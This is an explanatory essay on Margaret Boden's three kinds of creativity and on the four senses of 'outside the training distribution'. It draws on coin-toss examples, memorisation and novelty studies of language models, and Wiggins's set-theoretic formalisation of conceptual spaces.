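# Boden's three kinds of creativity as a test of whether generative models can go beyond their training data

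## Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British cognitive scientist who taught at the University of Sussex from 1965. According to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), she did much to define computational creativity, the study of whether and how computers can produce creative work. In *The Creative Mind* (1990, second edition 2004), she argued that people reach new ideas in three ways. In combinational creativity, they combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In exploratory creativity, they explore what an existing style of thinking allows. In transformational creativity, they change the style itself so that it allows ideas it used to rule out.

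Researchers now apply Boden's taxonomy to generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT and image generators. These models learn from a very large body of human work and then produce text or pictures that nobody has seen before. Skeptics tend to say that the models only recombine what they learned, and recombination is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity. The hope is that identifying which of the three kinds a model can manage could show, or at least clarify, how far it goes beyond its training data. Whether the taxonomy can do this depends a good deal on what Boden meant by it.

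### New, surprising and valuable

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to the 2004 edition, Boden says a creative idea or artefact must be new, surprising and of some value. Her "ideas" include theories and poems, but also recipes, jokes and vacuum cleaners. She thinks it makes more sense to ask how creative an idea is, and in which way, than to ask whether it is creative.

Boden distinguished two senses of "new." An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, so the girl's remark is not H-creative, but it clearly shows imagination. Every H-creative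 idea is also P-creative, and Boden thought P-creativity was the one to explain, because the puzzle is how people think of things they had never thought of before.

The distinction applies fairly well to machines. A language model whose training text includes *Macbeth* is like a girl who has read the play, and nobody should be impressed if it produces the knitting image. If the image appeared nowhere in its training text, the model would deserve as much credit, at least for novelty, as a girl who had not read the play. But a person can usually say whether she has read *Macbeth*, while it is hard to find out what was in several trillion words of training text.

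Novelty alone is easy to achieve, though. *Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) gives the example of a sentence about deckchairs on top of a mountain, three miles from some artificial flowers. Probably nobody had written it before, but any competent speaker of English could have, using the same grammar that produces every other English sentence. Boden therefore does not count it as creative in the deeper sense that interests her. Similarly, the absence of a model's output from its training data shows very little, since most long sentences that people write are absent from it too.

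Boden found value the hardest part of the definition to specify. Aesthetic values differ between cultures, change with fashion and are difficult to put into words, and she thought many arguments about creativity were really disagreements about value.

### Three kinds of surprise

Each of the three kinds of creativity surprises us in a different way. Combinational creativity surprises us because the combination was unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. Sleep and knitting are both familiar, but hardly anyone would put them together. Boden compares random combination to shaking marbles in a bag, and says that people keep a combination only if they find some intelligible link between the ideas. In Shakespeare's line, the link is that sleep mends a worried mind as a knitter mends a torn sleeve.

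Boden defines the other two kinds using the idea of a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking that a person usually picks up from a culture or peer group. Examples include a way of painting, a theory in chemistry, and the rules of the sonnet. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) says that generative rules define the space, much as grammar defines the sentences of English, and that people mostly follow these rules without being able to state them. The space contains everything the rules permit, including much that nobody has thought of yet.

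Exploratory creativity means finding new things in that space without changing its rules. The results are surprising because they show what a familiar style already allowed. One of Boden's favourite examples is the Prairie House, the low, open-plan type of home that the American architect Frank Lloyd Wright designed about forty times. An expert on Wright had called the unity of these houses "occult". Two researchers, Koning and Eizenberg, then wrote a grammar of three-dimensional shapes that generates Wright's own designs, as well as houses he never drew but that an educated eye immediately accepts as Prairie Houses. Boden (1994) points out in her lecture *Creativity* that the grammar also shows which choices most affect the rest of the design. The designer decides on the fireplace early, and much of the house depends on it, while balconies come late and affect little else.

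Transformational creativity changes the rules. Boden's standard example is tonal music, in which a piece must start and finish in its home key. Composers at first hardly left the home key, then allowed themselves a few excursions (modulations) into closely related keys, until by the late nineteenth century a single bar might contain several modulations. By then a listener could identify the home key only from the beginning and the end. Arnold Schoenberg dropped the home key altogether, which gave him atonal music. He proposed new constraints, such as using every note of the chromatic scale, but pieces that had been impossible in tonal music became possible. The chemist August Kekulé did something similar when he proposed that benzene is a ring of carbon atoms, at a time when chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings.

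Transformational creativity causes a different kind of surprise. Boden writes that Schoenberg and Kekulé offer "not an improbability but a satisfying, and potentially productive, impossibility". An idea is always impossible relative to some set of rules. Teaching notes from the University of Sussex quote the 1990 book as saying that whoever calls an idea creative has to name "the generative principles with respect to which it is impossible". Anyone who says that a model has been transformationally creative therefore has to explain which rules it broke.

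Boden acknowledges that the line between exploring and transforming a conceptual space is not very sharp, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was not possible before. A neo-Palladian villa with semicircular window bays breaks with Palladio, who built virtually no curves, but it is still recognisably Palladian. She calls such changes tweaking and counts them as exploration, leaving it to judgement whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. In her 1998 paper *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, she adds that the distinction can be clearer when the space is better defined. Later authors have tried to clarify it by defining conceptual spaces formally.

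### What she thought computers could do

Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer. A program can easily put two stored ideas together, but producing combinations that are often worth having is difficult because it takes the huge store of knowledge and associations that an adult builds up over a lifetime. The best example she could find was JAPE, a program by Kim Binsted that made punning riddles from a network of more than 30,000 units and nine fixed types of joke. It called a depressed train "a low-comotive". When Binsted tested the riddles on children, they found jokes from joke books funnier, but the gap disappeared once she left out the riddles from JAPE's weakest joke types.

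Programs had done much better at exploration. AARON, a program by the painter Harold Cohen, made drawings that galleries around the world exhibited. David Cope's program Emmy composed in the manner of Bach, Chopin and others, well enough that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought this impossible, changed his mind. A family of programs called BACON recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. In all these cases, though, a human expert had supplied the space the program explored. BACON's programmers told it to look for mathematical relations, whereas the great achievement of the early physicists was to ask whether there were any to find. Boden remarked that a program that improvised jazz in the style of Charlie Parker never moved outside "Parker-space".

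Boden thought transformational creativity was possible for computers. A program can contain rules for changing its own rules, and evolutionary programs do this by making random changes to themselves and breeding from the best results. Karl Sims's graphics program showed a person twelve images at a time and bred the next generation from the one or two that the person chose. The new images often looked nothing like their parents. Boden judged the program "almost too transformational", because no style lasted long enough for anyone to explore it. The program also could not evaluate the images, so a person had to choose. In her view, it is easy to change the rules but hard to know whether the change was worth making, because a new space needs new standards of value. In 1998 she wrote that transformational originality in AI was "only just beginning".

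Boden was later unenthusiastic about deep learning, the layered neural networks that today's models also use. Google's DeepDream, released in July 2015, repeatedly exaggerates a feature that a neural network has detected in an image until, for example, dogs' noses sprout from a human face. Boden granted that this yields novel combinations, and that one of them might set an artist thinking. But she denied that it could make collages, because a collage artist places each item for reasons of theme, colour and balance, and nobody understood deep networks well enough to steer DeepDream by such reasons. She saw a small clue to a better approach in AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, because it combined learned pattern matching with an explicit search through possible moves.

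Some of this is dated. Boden ranked combination last because no program had a human-sized stock of associations, and she did not expect one soon. Language models now acquire something like that stock from their training text. If her reason was right, the ranking should be reversed, with these models strongest at combination. The other difficulty, evaluation, remains.

### How a generative model produces something new

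A generative model learns from examples and then produces new items of the same general kind. The KDnuggets article *Are Deep Neural Networks Creative?* (2016) defines it as a model that approximates the distribution underlying its training data and provides a way to sample from that approximation. The distribution assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Most image generators sample by starting with random noise and removing it step by step until a picture is left.

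A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

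where P(x₂ | x₁) means the probability of the second token given the first, and so on.

If the text so far is "Sleep is like a", the model might give "river" a probability of 5% and "seamstress" a probability of 0.05%. Either can be chosen, but "river" is a hundred times more likely. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely words. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 2, "river" is only ten times more likely than "seamstress". Raising the temperature is an easy way to get unfamiliar combinations, but it has the same weakness as Boden's bag of marbles, because more of the results will be odd and nothing in the setting makes more of them apt.

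The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model over a vast body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (internal numbers, often many billions of them) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers do not program in the rules of grammar or of the sonnet. If the model acquires anything like a conceptual space, it does so because following such rules helps it predict the next token. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, and shifts the model towards that kind of output.

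Reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, trains a model partly on its own work. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. A model after RL can therefore be good at things that no human example showed it. But if the model never makes a successful attempt, there is nothing to reinforce. Somebody also has to supply the score, which is Boden's evaluation problem again. Software can check whether a proof is valid, but it can't check whether a poem is good, or at least not in the same way.

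### A description, and a later use of it

Boden's scheme describes ideas and the minds that have them, and its conceptual spaces belong to people and cultures. It does not refer to training data or include a statistical test. She thought that identifying creativity was "not a purely scientific matter", because society has to judge what is valuable.

Boden also cared about how an idea came about, which cannot be tested from outputs alone. Her best illustration is a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the early days of AI. Asked to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, it found an elegant proof that matched, line for line, one the mathematician Pappus had given in the fourth century. But Pappus had imagined lifting the triangle out of the plane and turning it over, which takes a third dimension that plane geometry does not have. The program had no representation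 of a third dimension, and it found the proof by brute search, handling triangles as lists of letters. Boden concluded that Pappus had been creative and the program had not.

One can apply her categories to language models without any test. In *Which of the three forms of creativity is GAI capable of?*, Carrigan quotes her 2016 book and writes that Claude and ChatGPT combine with more range and speed than people, explore far less well than people even with careful prompting, and might occasionally transform something by trial and error. This fits the guess about combination above, but it is one user's impression. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) more systematically examine large language models against her criteria of value, novelty and surprise. The benchmarks go further by training a model on one set of problems, testing it on another, and using her three kinds to label the gap between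 the two sets. Their designers devised the statistical part themselves.

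## What "outside the training distribution" can mean

"Outside the training distribution" can mean four things. It can mean that an output is not in the training set, the examples the model learned from, or that it is improbable or untypical under the distribution those examples came from. More strictly, it can mean that the distribution could never have produced the output, or that the output lies outside the region the examples span. In benchmarks, the phrase usually means that the model has to solve problems from a different source than its training problems, for instance longer or harder ones.

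Writers often switch between these meanings. Franceschelli and Musolesi, for example, count a text as P-novel if it is missing from the model's training set, but a few lines later they attribute high novelty to accidental "out-of-distribution productions" or unusual prompts. Yet a model can routinely produce things missing from its training set without any accident, as a model of a biased coin does when it generates a new sequence of flips.

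### A coin that lands heads nine times in ten

Suppose a coin comes up heads 90% of the time, and each example is a list of 100 tosses in order. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 10³⁰. The most likely is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Any particular list with 90 heads and 10 tails has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 8 in 10¹⁵, which makes it 3.5 billion times less likely than all heads. But about 17 trillion lists have exactly 90 heads, so together they come up 13% of the time. About 94% of lists drawn have between 85 and 95 heads.

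If the training set is a million of these lists, the all-heads list will appear in it about 27 times. A particular list with 90 heads has about an 8 in a billion chance of appearing even once. If someone tosses the same coin another 100 times in the same way, the new list will be missing from the training set about 999 times in 1,000. A program that had learned only the coin's bias would produce unseen lists almost every time, and they would be fully in-distribution.

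### Missing from the training set

To check whether a model's output is new in this weak sense, researchers search the training text for sequences from the output, usually n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes the first tool to do this in real time against a model's full training data of several trillion tokens, taking about 4.5 seconds per answer.

The amount of overlap depends heavily on n, the length of the runs compared. Almost any run of three words has occurred somewhere before, and almost no run of 300 has, so an overlap figure means little without the length. It also needs a baseline, because new human text overlaps with old text too. In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026), text held back from training shared 11% of its 13-token runs and 1% of its 50-token runs with the training text from the same source.

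Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how much models repeat their training text. They tested three models whose training text is public: OLMo 3 32B, trained on about 6 trillion tokens; Comma, a smaller model; and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish. For each kind of prompt, they generated 10,000 passages of up to 256 tokens and searched the training text for exact matches. They concentrated on matches of at least 50 tokens (150 to 200 characters), because short ones happen by chance. None of the human sentences they used as prompts occurs whole in the training text, but these sentences still matched it for 6.5 to 8 tokens on average.

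| What the model received | Passages with an exact match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| An unseen sentence close to the training material | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure is for OLMo 3, and 72 of the 100 matched passages that the researchers inspected for that model were coding exercises or code. Unprompted output is mostly boilerplate that appears many times in the training text, such as software licences and page templates. These passages are a bit like the all-heads list, because each is so likely by itself that the training set contains several copies. When the prompt was an everyday sentence to continue, fewer than one in a hundred passages contained a long match.

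All three are base models, which have had no fine-tuning as assistants, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the results to models that have. The evidence for assistants is narrower. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), GPT and Claude models wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. Outside the abstracts, the generated papers shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals, and the longest shared sequences were entries in reference lists. But the study compared each generated paper only with its original, not with other text in the model's training data.

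Older figures look higher, mainly because the test was looser. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) counted matching strings as short as 50 characters, about ten words, and found that 8–15% of the text from then-current chat models was already online. Tutorials and encyclopedia entries overlapped far more than stories did. For people doing the same writing tasks, the median overlap was zero, but the average for film reviews was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised.

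Exact matching also misses paraphrase, so a model that retells a news story in new words would count as entirely novel. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore searched by meaning. Their method turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar content, and finds the closest passage in the full pre-training text. It then divides the similarity by the score that unseen human writing gets, so a result of 1 means the passage is as close to the training text as new human writing is. When models from SmolLM, a family of small open models, continued 1,000 tokens of a real document, they scored about 1, though a newer version was slightly less novel. Without a document to continue, their output was closer to the training text.

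Davydov and colleagues point out that nonsense easily counts as novel under their measure, so in some comparisons they counted only correct answers. The Creativity Index in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) has a different problem. It estimates how much of a text one could rebuild from snippets in a collection of web text, so any text already in that collection, such as *Macbeth*, scores zero.

### Improbable, or untypical

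Absence from the training data is too easy to achieve to be a good test of whether an output is out-of-distribution (OOD), but low probability is also an unreliable test. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. A rule that flagged improbable sequences would therefore pass all heads as the most normal result and flag sequences with 90 heads, which the coin ordinarily produces. But anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect a different coin.

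Information theory has a better notion, the typical set. It contains the sequences that are about as improbable as one should expect. The improbability of a sequence, measured in bits, is −log₂ P, and the entropy H is the average improbability per toss. A sequence of n tosses is typical if

| −(1/n) log₂ P(x₁, …, xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

for some small margin ε. For this coin H is 0.469 bits. A list with 90 heads comes out at exactly 0.469 bits per toss, whereas all heads comes out at 0.152. It is too probable to be typical.

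Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, discuss a model called Glow that was trained on small photographs of things like frogs, ships and trucks. It gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs, yet it never generated anything that looked like a house number. Another model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave an all-black image the highest probability of any image the researchers tried, but never generated one.

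Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test based on typicality. It averages the improbability of a batch of images under the model and checks whether the result is close enough to the figure for the training images. The test caught several of the cases where plain probability had failed, but its results for the same pair of image collections varied drastically between types of model.

Typicality has a further weakness for judging creativity, where the question is usually about one poem or one proof. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that nobody had yet made typicality work for single items from general distributions. The coin example suggests why. Ninety heads followed by ten tails looks very suspicious, but it has the same probability as any other sequence of 90 heads and ten tails, so it passes the typicality test.

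A model's output is drawn from the model's own distribution, so it will nearly always be typical of that distribution, but it may not be typical of human writing. Since nobody has a formula for the distribution of human writing, one substitute is to estimate probabilities from counts in the training text, using shorter phrases when a long one never occurs. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) did this for OLMo models and compared the scores with the judgements of expert writers. About 91% of the most improbable expressions did not strike the experts as creative, and Boden's deckchairs on the mountain would also score as improbable without being creative.

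### Outside the support

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. The coin's support is all 10³⁰ lists of heads and tails, so it excludes any list in which the coin lands on its edge. A skeptic seems to need "outside the training distribution" to mean outside the support, because that would let them say that some outputs are impossible for a model.

Asking whether a language model can produce a particular output is not very informative, because the answer is always yes. The last step of the computation turns the model's scores into probabilities, using a function that never returns zero. Every token therefore has some chance of coming next, and every finite string of tokens has a nonzero probability, including every proof and every poem that anyone will ever write. The same is true of a program that types random letters. It is more useful to ask how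 likely the output is and how many attempts it would take.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A related benchmark metric, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With p at 1 in 1,000, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of success and five thousand give 99%. With p at 1 in 10¹⁵, no realistic number of attempts is enough, even though the answer is in the support of the model's distribution.

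The probability p should be the chance that a model produces any valid version of a proof, rather than one exact wording. An exact string of several hundred tokens nearly always has a minute probability, but a proof can be worded in many ways, and the probabilities of those wordings add up. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, any particular sequence of 100 flips with 90 heads is very unlikely, but the chance of getting exactly 90 heads is about 13%.

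In practice, the software often removes some possibilities. For example, Barmina and colleagues set top-p, a common sampling setting, to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Some strings then have probability zero. But a user can easily change the setting, so it isn't evidence of what the model learned.

The support of the training distribution is harder still to determine, because no one can tell from a sample which unseen items are impossible and which have merely not come up. A million lists cover a tiny fraction of those the coin can produce. Researchers can only be sure of the support if they build the distribution themselves. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, using small puzzles inspired by Boden's first two kinds of creativity. In one puzzle, every valid output names two "siblings"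 and the "parent" they share in a hidden network, and the model is trained on only some of the valid triples. It gets credit for triples that are valid, different from each other and absent from the training set. The researchers describe this as an in-distribution form of novelty.

Another constructed case, an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), does leave the support. A small transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) learned to fit curves from example points. After training on a single cosine wave, it did worse on mixtures of three waves the further they were from its training curves. With a more suitable set of training curves, its error was negligible even where the training distribution had zero density. The proposed explanation is that the new curves could still be made by scaling and adding the old ones. This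 suggests that leaving the support need not be much of an achievement either.

### Outside the region the examples span

People who say that neural networks "only interpolate" usually have a geometric picture in mind. Each example is a point in space, and the model can fill in between the points but cannot go past them. The standard way to make this exact is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the examples:

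x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_N x_N, where every α is at least 0 and they add up to 1.

For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the region a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside it counts as extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this definition stops being useful when each example consists of many numbers, as an image does. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero if N is below 2^(d/2)/d. That threshold grows exponentially with d and is already about 11 trillion points at d = 100.

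This is because a point inside the hull cannot be more extreme than all the examples in any direction. In two dimensions, there are few directions in which a new point could be more extreme. In hundreds of dimensions, there are so many that an ordinary new point nearly always is in at least one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains this in terms of volume, which in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary of a shape. In a ball of 1,000 dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius holds more than 99.99% of the volume.

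Balestriero and colleagues found the same in real data. They represented each test image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by some of the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for it. With 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. Networks still classify images outside the hull well, so by this definition they routinely extrapolate successfully. The researchers concluded that being inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalise.

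If heads is 1 and tails is 0, each list in the coin example is a corner of a cube in 100 dimensions. No corner is an average of other corners, because an average is exactly 1 in some position only if every list in it has a 1 there, and likewise for 0. Every list missing from the training set therefore lies outside the hull, which makes 999 out of 1,000 ordinary draws extrapolation. But if each list is described only by its number of heads, the million training lists range from roughly 73 to 100, and almost every new list falls within that range, so the same draws count as interpolation.

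Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) raised this objection in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* and found the same reversal in small image classifiers. The layer he examined had 128 numbers per image, but a second network could compress these to 8, or in some cases 4, and rebuild them without loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated something like this, and argued that it does not help if the data lie on a thin curve, because the hull of a winding curve still has many dimensions. The disagreement is over whether one may straighten the curve before checking if the test images lie inside the hull.

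Bonnasse-Gahot then tested whether the hull mattered. He represented each image with 16 numbers, which put about half of the test images inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor of correct classification than whether the image was inside the hull. Images inside the hull but far from any example were at risk of being misclassified, while those just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. He took this as evidence that the networks do interpolate, in the sense of working well only near their examples. This claim about distance seems to be the defensible part of the skeptic's position, at least for these small classifiers. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) likewise warns against treating everything outside the hull as out-of-distribution.

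Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, distinguishes two ways a point can lie outside the training examples. It may lie past them in a direction in which they already vary, or it may lie in a direction in which they do not vary at all, which he calls hyperpolation. If every training list began with heads, a list beginning with tails would be an instance of hyperpolation. Ord gives the example of a lamp that throws a patch of light with a hyperbolic edge onto a wall. From the flat patch alone, one can guess the whole cone of light in the room. Ord connects hyperpolation with Boden's transformational creativity, which can add a dimension to a conceptual space. This boundary is more interesting than the hull, but what counts as a new direction still depends on how one describes the examples.

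### Problems from a shifted source

In the remaining sense, test problems are out-of-distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training data. For the coin, the test could use lists of 200 tosses, or a coin that lands heads only 80% of the time. A single list with 85 heads could easily have come from either coin, so you need many lists to detect the shift.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests simple shifts from the training data using strings of letters. A model is trained to transform strings such as APPL, then tested on the same string, the same letters in a new order (PALP), or a string with a letter that did not appear in training (APPY). Other tests use longer strings or longer chains of reasoning. The benchmarks OMEGA and DELTA include more ambitious shifts of this kind for mathematics and code.

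Whether a test is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on which stage of training it is compared with. Language models are trained in several stages, and *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes defining OOD separately for each. A geometry problem may be unlike any of the few thousand problems used for fine-tuning but common in the textbooks and forums in the pre-training text. If the model solves it, that may show only that it memorized the textbooks.

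Generalising from one distribution shift to another is also risky. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested models on several shifted test sets during fine-tuning. After allowing for performance on ordinary problems, they found that for some models, doing better on one shifted set went with doing better on another, while for other models it went with doing worse.

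### When outsiders cannot see the training data

All four senses refer to the training data, which the developers of leading models do not publish. Aerni and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and none of the models had a disclosed training set. Most models with downloadable weights also come without their training data, so Barmina and colleagues had few to choose from.

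Aerni and colleagues used 10 terabytes of web text from up to March 2022 as a stand-in for the training data. A match in such a collection shows that the words already existed, but the lack of a match shows much less, because the model may have been trained on a book or private document that isn't in the collection. The researchers therefore present their figures as a lower bound. An outsider who searches this way can often show that a passage from a leading model is not new, but can hardly ever show that it is new.

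Another option is to train a model from scratch on text that one controls. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) takes this approach because true OOD data are hard to define for a model trained on much of the web. The paper trains a small model on children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then tests it on stories with typos added. One can be nearly certain that the typos are new to the model, but they are a much simpler kind of novelty than a new theorem.

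Researchers can use dates to test the large models themselves, because a model's training text cannot contain accounts of events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which that text ends. Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles about real events from before and after their cutoffs. The articles about earlier events overlapped with existing web text almost twice as much as those about later events.

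## Conceptual spaces and their transformation, defined formally

Boden mostly explained conceptual spaces and their rules through examples. Critics often complained that her account lacked detail and didn't make clear how its parts fitted together. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to fix this by putting her ideas into set notation. Most later formal work builds on that framework or criticizes it.

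### Membership, search and value

Wiggins starts with a universe, U, that contains every possible item, finished or unfinished, including the empty item that a creator begins with. Transformation is meaningful only if U is larger than the conceptual space, because otherwise a creator could in principle reach any item by exploring.

Three sets of rules then apply to U:

- R says which items belong to the conceptual space, C. So C = {x ∈ U : R accepts x}.
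- T is a creator's strategy for getting from the items they already have to new ones. It takes a list of items and returns another list. The items a creator can reach are all those that turn up if they start from the empty item and apply T again and again.
- E says which items are valuable.

Boden did not distinguish R from T. Wiggins separates them because two people can work in the same style with very different techniques. An expert organist can harmonise a chorale melody in the style of Bach at first sight, while a beginning student struggles, although both may be following the same R. An item can also belong to C but be unreachable under someone's T, so that person will never find it even though the style allows it.

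Exploration means using T to find undiscovered items in C. There are two kinds of transformation. An R-transformation, the kind Boden had in mind, replaces R with new rules R′ and so turns C into a new space C′. A T-transformation replaces T and leaves C unchanged, though it may bring other parts of C within reach. Wiggins regards a new T as a change in one person's technique and a new R as a change in the rules for everyone working in the domain. Wiggins (2019), in *A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems*, later used the same terms to describe the development of art music from the tenth century to the twentieth.

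T can produce items outside C. Wiggins calls this aberration, a deliberately pejorative name that reflects how people often greet departures from an accepted style. If some of these items rate well under E, the sensible response is to widen R to include them and adjust T so that it stops producing the others. Breaking a rule is therefore only part of a transformation. For example, a language model sampled at a high temperature writes many ungrammatical sentences, but these do not change the rules of English.

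To apply this to a model, it seems better to take R from the model's judgements about what is valid, and T from what it produces, than to have R accept everything to which the model gives a nonzero probability. With the latter choice, C contains every possible string and equals U, so the model could never transform anything. Suppose a model always accepted a certain type of proof when shown one, but never wrote one in ten thousand attempts. If it writes such proofs after more training, its T has changed. If it had instead rejected them as invalid before the training, and accepted and wrote them afterwards, its R would have changed. Someone who sees only the finished proof cannot tell which happened, and Wiggins says much the same about human creators.

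### Kekulé's ring in this notation

Boden's benzene example is small enough to write out. Let U contain every way of joining carbon and hydrogen atoms with bonds. A simplified version of what chemists assumed before Kekulé, ignoring branched molecules, has two rules:

r₁: every carbon atom has four bonds and every hydrogen atom has one.

r₂: the carbon atoms form an open chain, with two ends.

Let b be Kekulé's ring of six carbon atoms, each with one hydrogen atom, with alternating single and double bonds between the carbons. Each carbon has one bond to its hydrogen, one to the neighbour on one side and two to the neighbour on the other, so b obeys r₁. But a ring has no ends, so b breaks r₂. With R = {r₁, r₂}, b is in U but not in C. If Kekulé drops r₂, the rules become R′ = {r₁}, and b is in C′.

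E, the evaluation standard, stayed the same throughout. Wiggins points out that chemists wanted a structure that explained the chemical data, whatever its shape, so they accepted the ring by a standard they already held. This makes benzene an easier case than atonal music, where listeners who judged a piece by how it returned to the home key would also have needed a new standard.

Kekulé could instead have kept r₂ and added an exception for b alone, so that C′ = C ∪ {b}. Technically this is also an R-transformation. Wiggins uses such cases to argue against Boden's view that transformation matters more than exploration, because it is hard to see why adding a single item should count for more than finding an extremely elusive item that R already allowed. Dropping r₂ altogether, by contrast, also admits all the other rings, such as the two fused rings of naphthalene, and gives chemists much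 more to explore.

Both changes allow the same drawing of benzene, so we cannot tell from the drawing which one took place. If a model proposed the ring, we would have to check whether it later used other rings before concluding that it had dropped the rule.

### Exploration one level up

Wiggins does think exploring and transforming are really different, and his way of distinguishing them is probably the most influential part of the framework. R and T are themselves written in a language, L, so the possible rule sets in L form a universe of their own. A second group of rules can be used to search it. R_L determines which rule sets are well formed, T_L specifies how to get from one to another, and E_L determines which are worth having. Transforming the original space is then just exploring the space of rule sets, as Alan Bundy had suggested informally in 1994.

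Suppose T_L is the crude strategy of deleting one rule at a time, which gives two possible moves from {r₁, r₂}. Deleting r₁ leaves a chemistry of open chains in which a carbon atom may have nine bonds. Deleting r₂ leaves a chemistry that allows rings. Under Wiggins's minimal version of E_L, a new rule set is valuable if it lets the creator reach at least one new item that the old E values. Deleting r₂ passes because it makes benzene reachable, while deleting r₁ presumably fails because no molecule with nine-bonded carbon explains any data. This is quick to check with two rules. With hundreds of rules, and the option of rewriting them as well as deleting them, there are vastly more candidates, and judging each one requires its own search.

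On this view, any program that can search can also transform, as long as someone gives it rule sets to search through. The Universe of Thoughts method for language models, for example, searches over rules. But such a program cannot adopt a rule that L cannot express. One could search over languages too, but Wiggins leaves for later the question of what a further level would mean.

Wiggins adds a condition that is harder to apply to machines: a creator must in some sense be aware of the rules it is changing. He calls a happy accident "serendipitous" creativity instead. It is unclear how much awareness this requires. The random rule changes in Karl Sims's graphics program may satisfy the notation, though nobody would call the program self-aware. For a language model, one could at least check whether it can state a rule before dropping it and say what else the change would allow. This would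 still be weak evidence, because a model can explain a rule change afterwards even if the explanation played no part in it.

The published framework also never defines when one creative system is a transformation of another, as Ritchie notes in *A closer look at creativity as search*. The upper level determines which possible systems are acceptable, valuable and reachable, but not which one is the new system. Ritchie proposes calling a system a revision of an earlier one if the upper-level search can reach it from there, and a transformation if what counts as acceptable has also changed. A change to T alone is then only a revision.

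### The same step under two descriptions

The benzene calculation depended on including r₂ in the rules. A chemist could instead have described the field by r₁ alone, arguing that molecules are whatever can be built from four-bonded carbon and that people had so far happened to draw only chains. Under that description, b was in C all along and Kekulé was exploring. His idea, the data and the molecule are the same in both cases, and only the prior description of the space differs.

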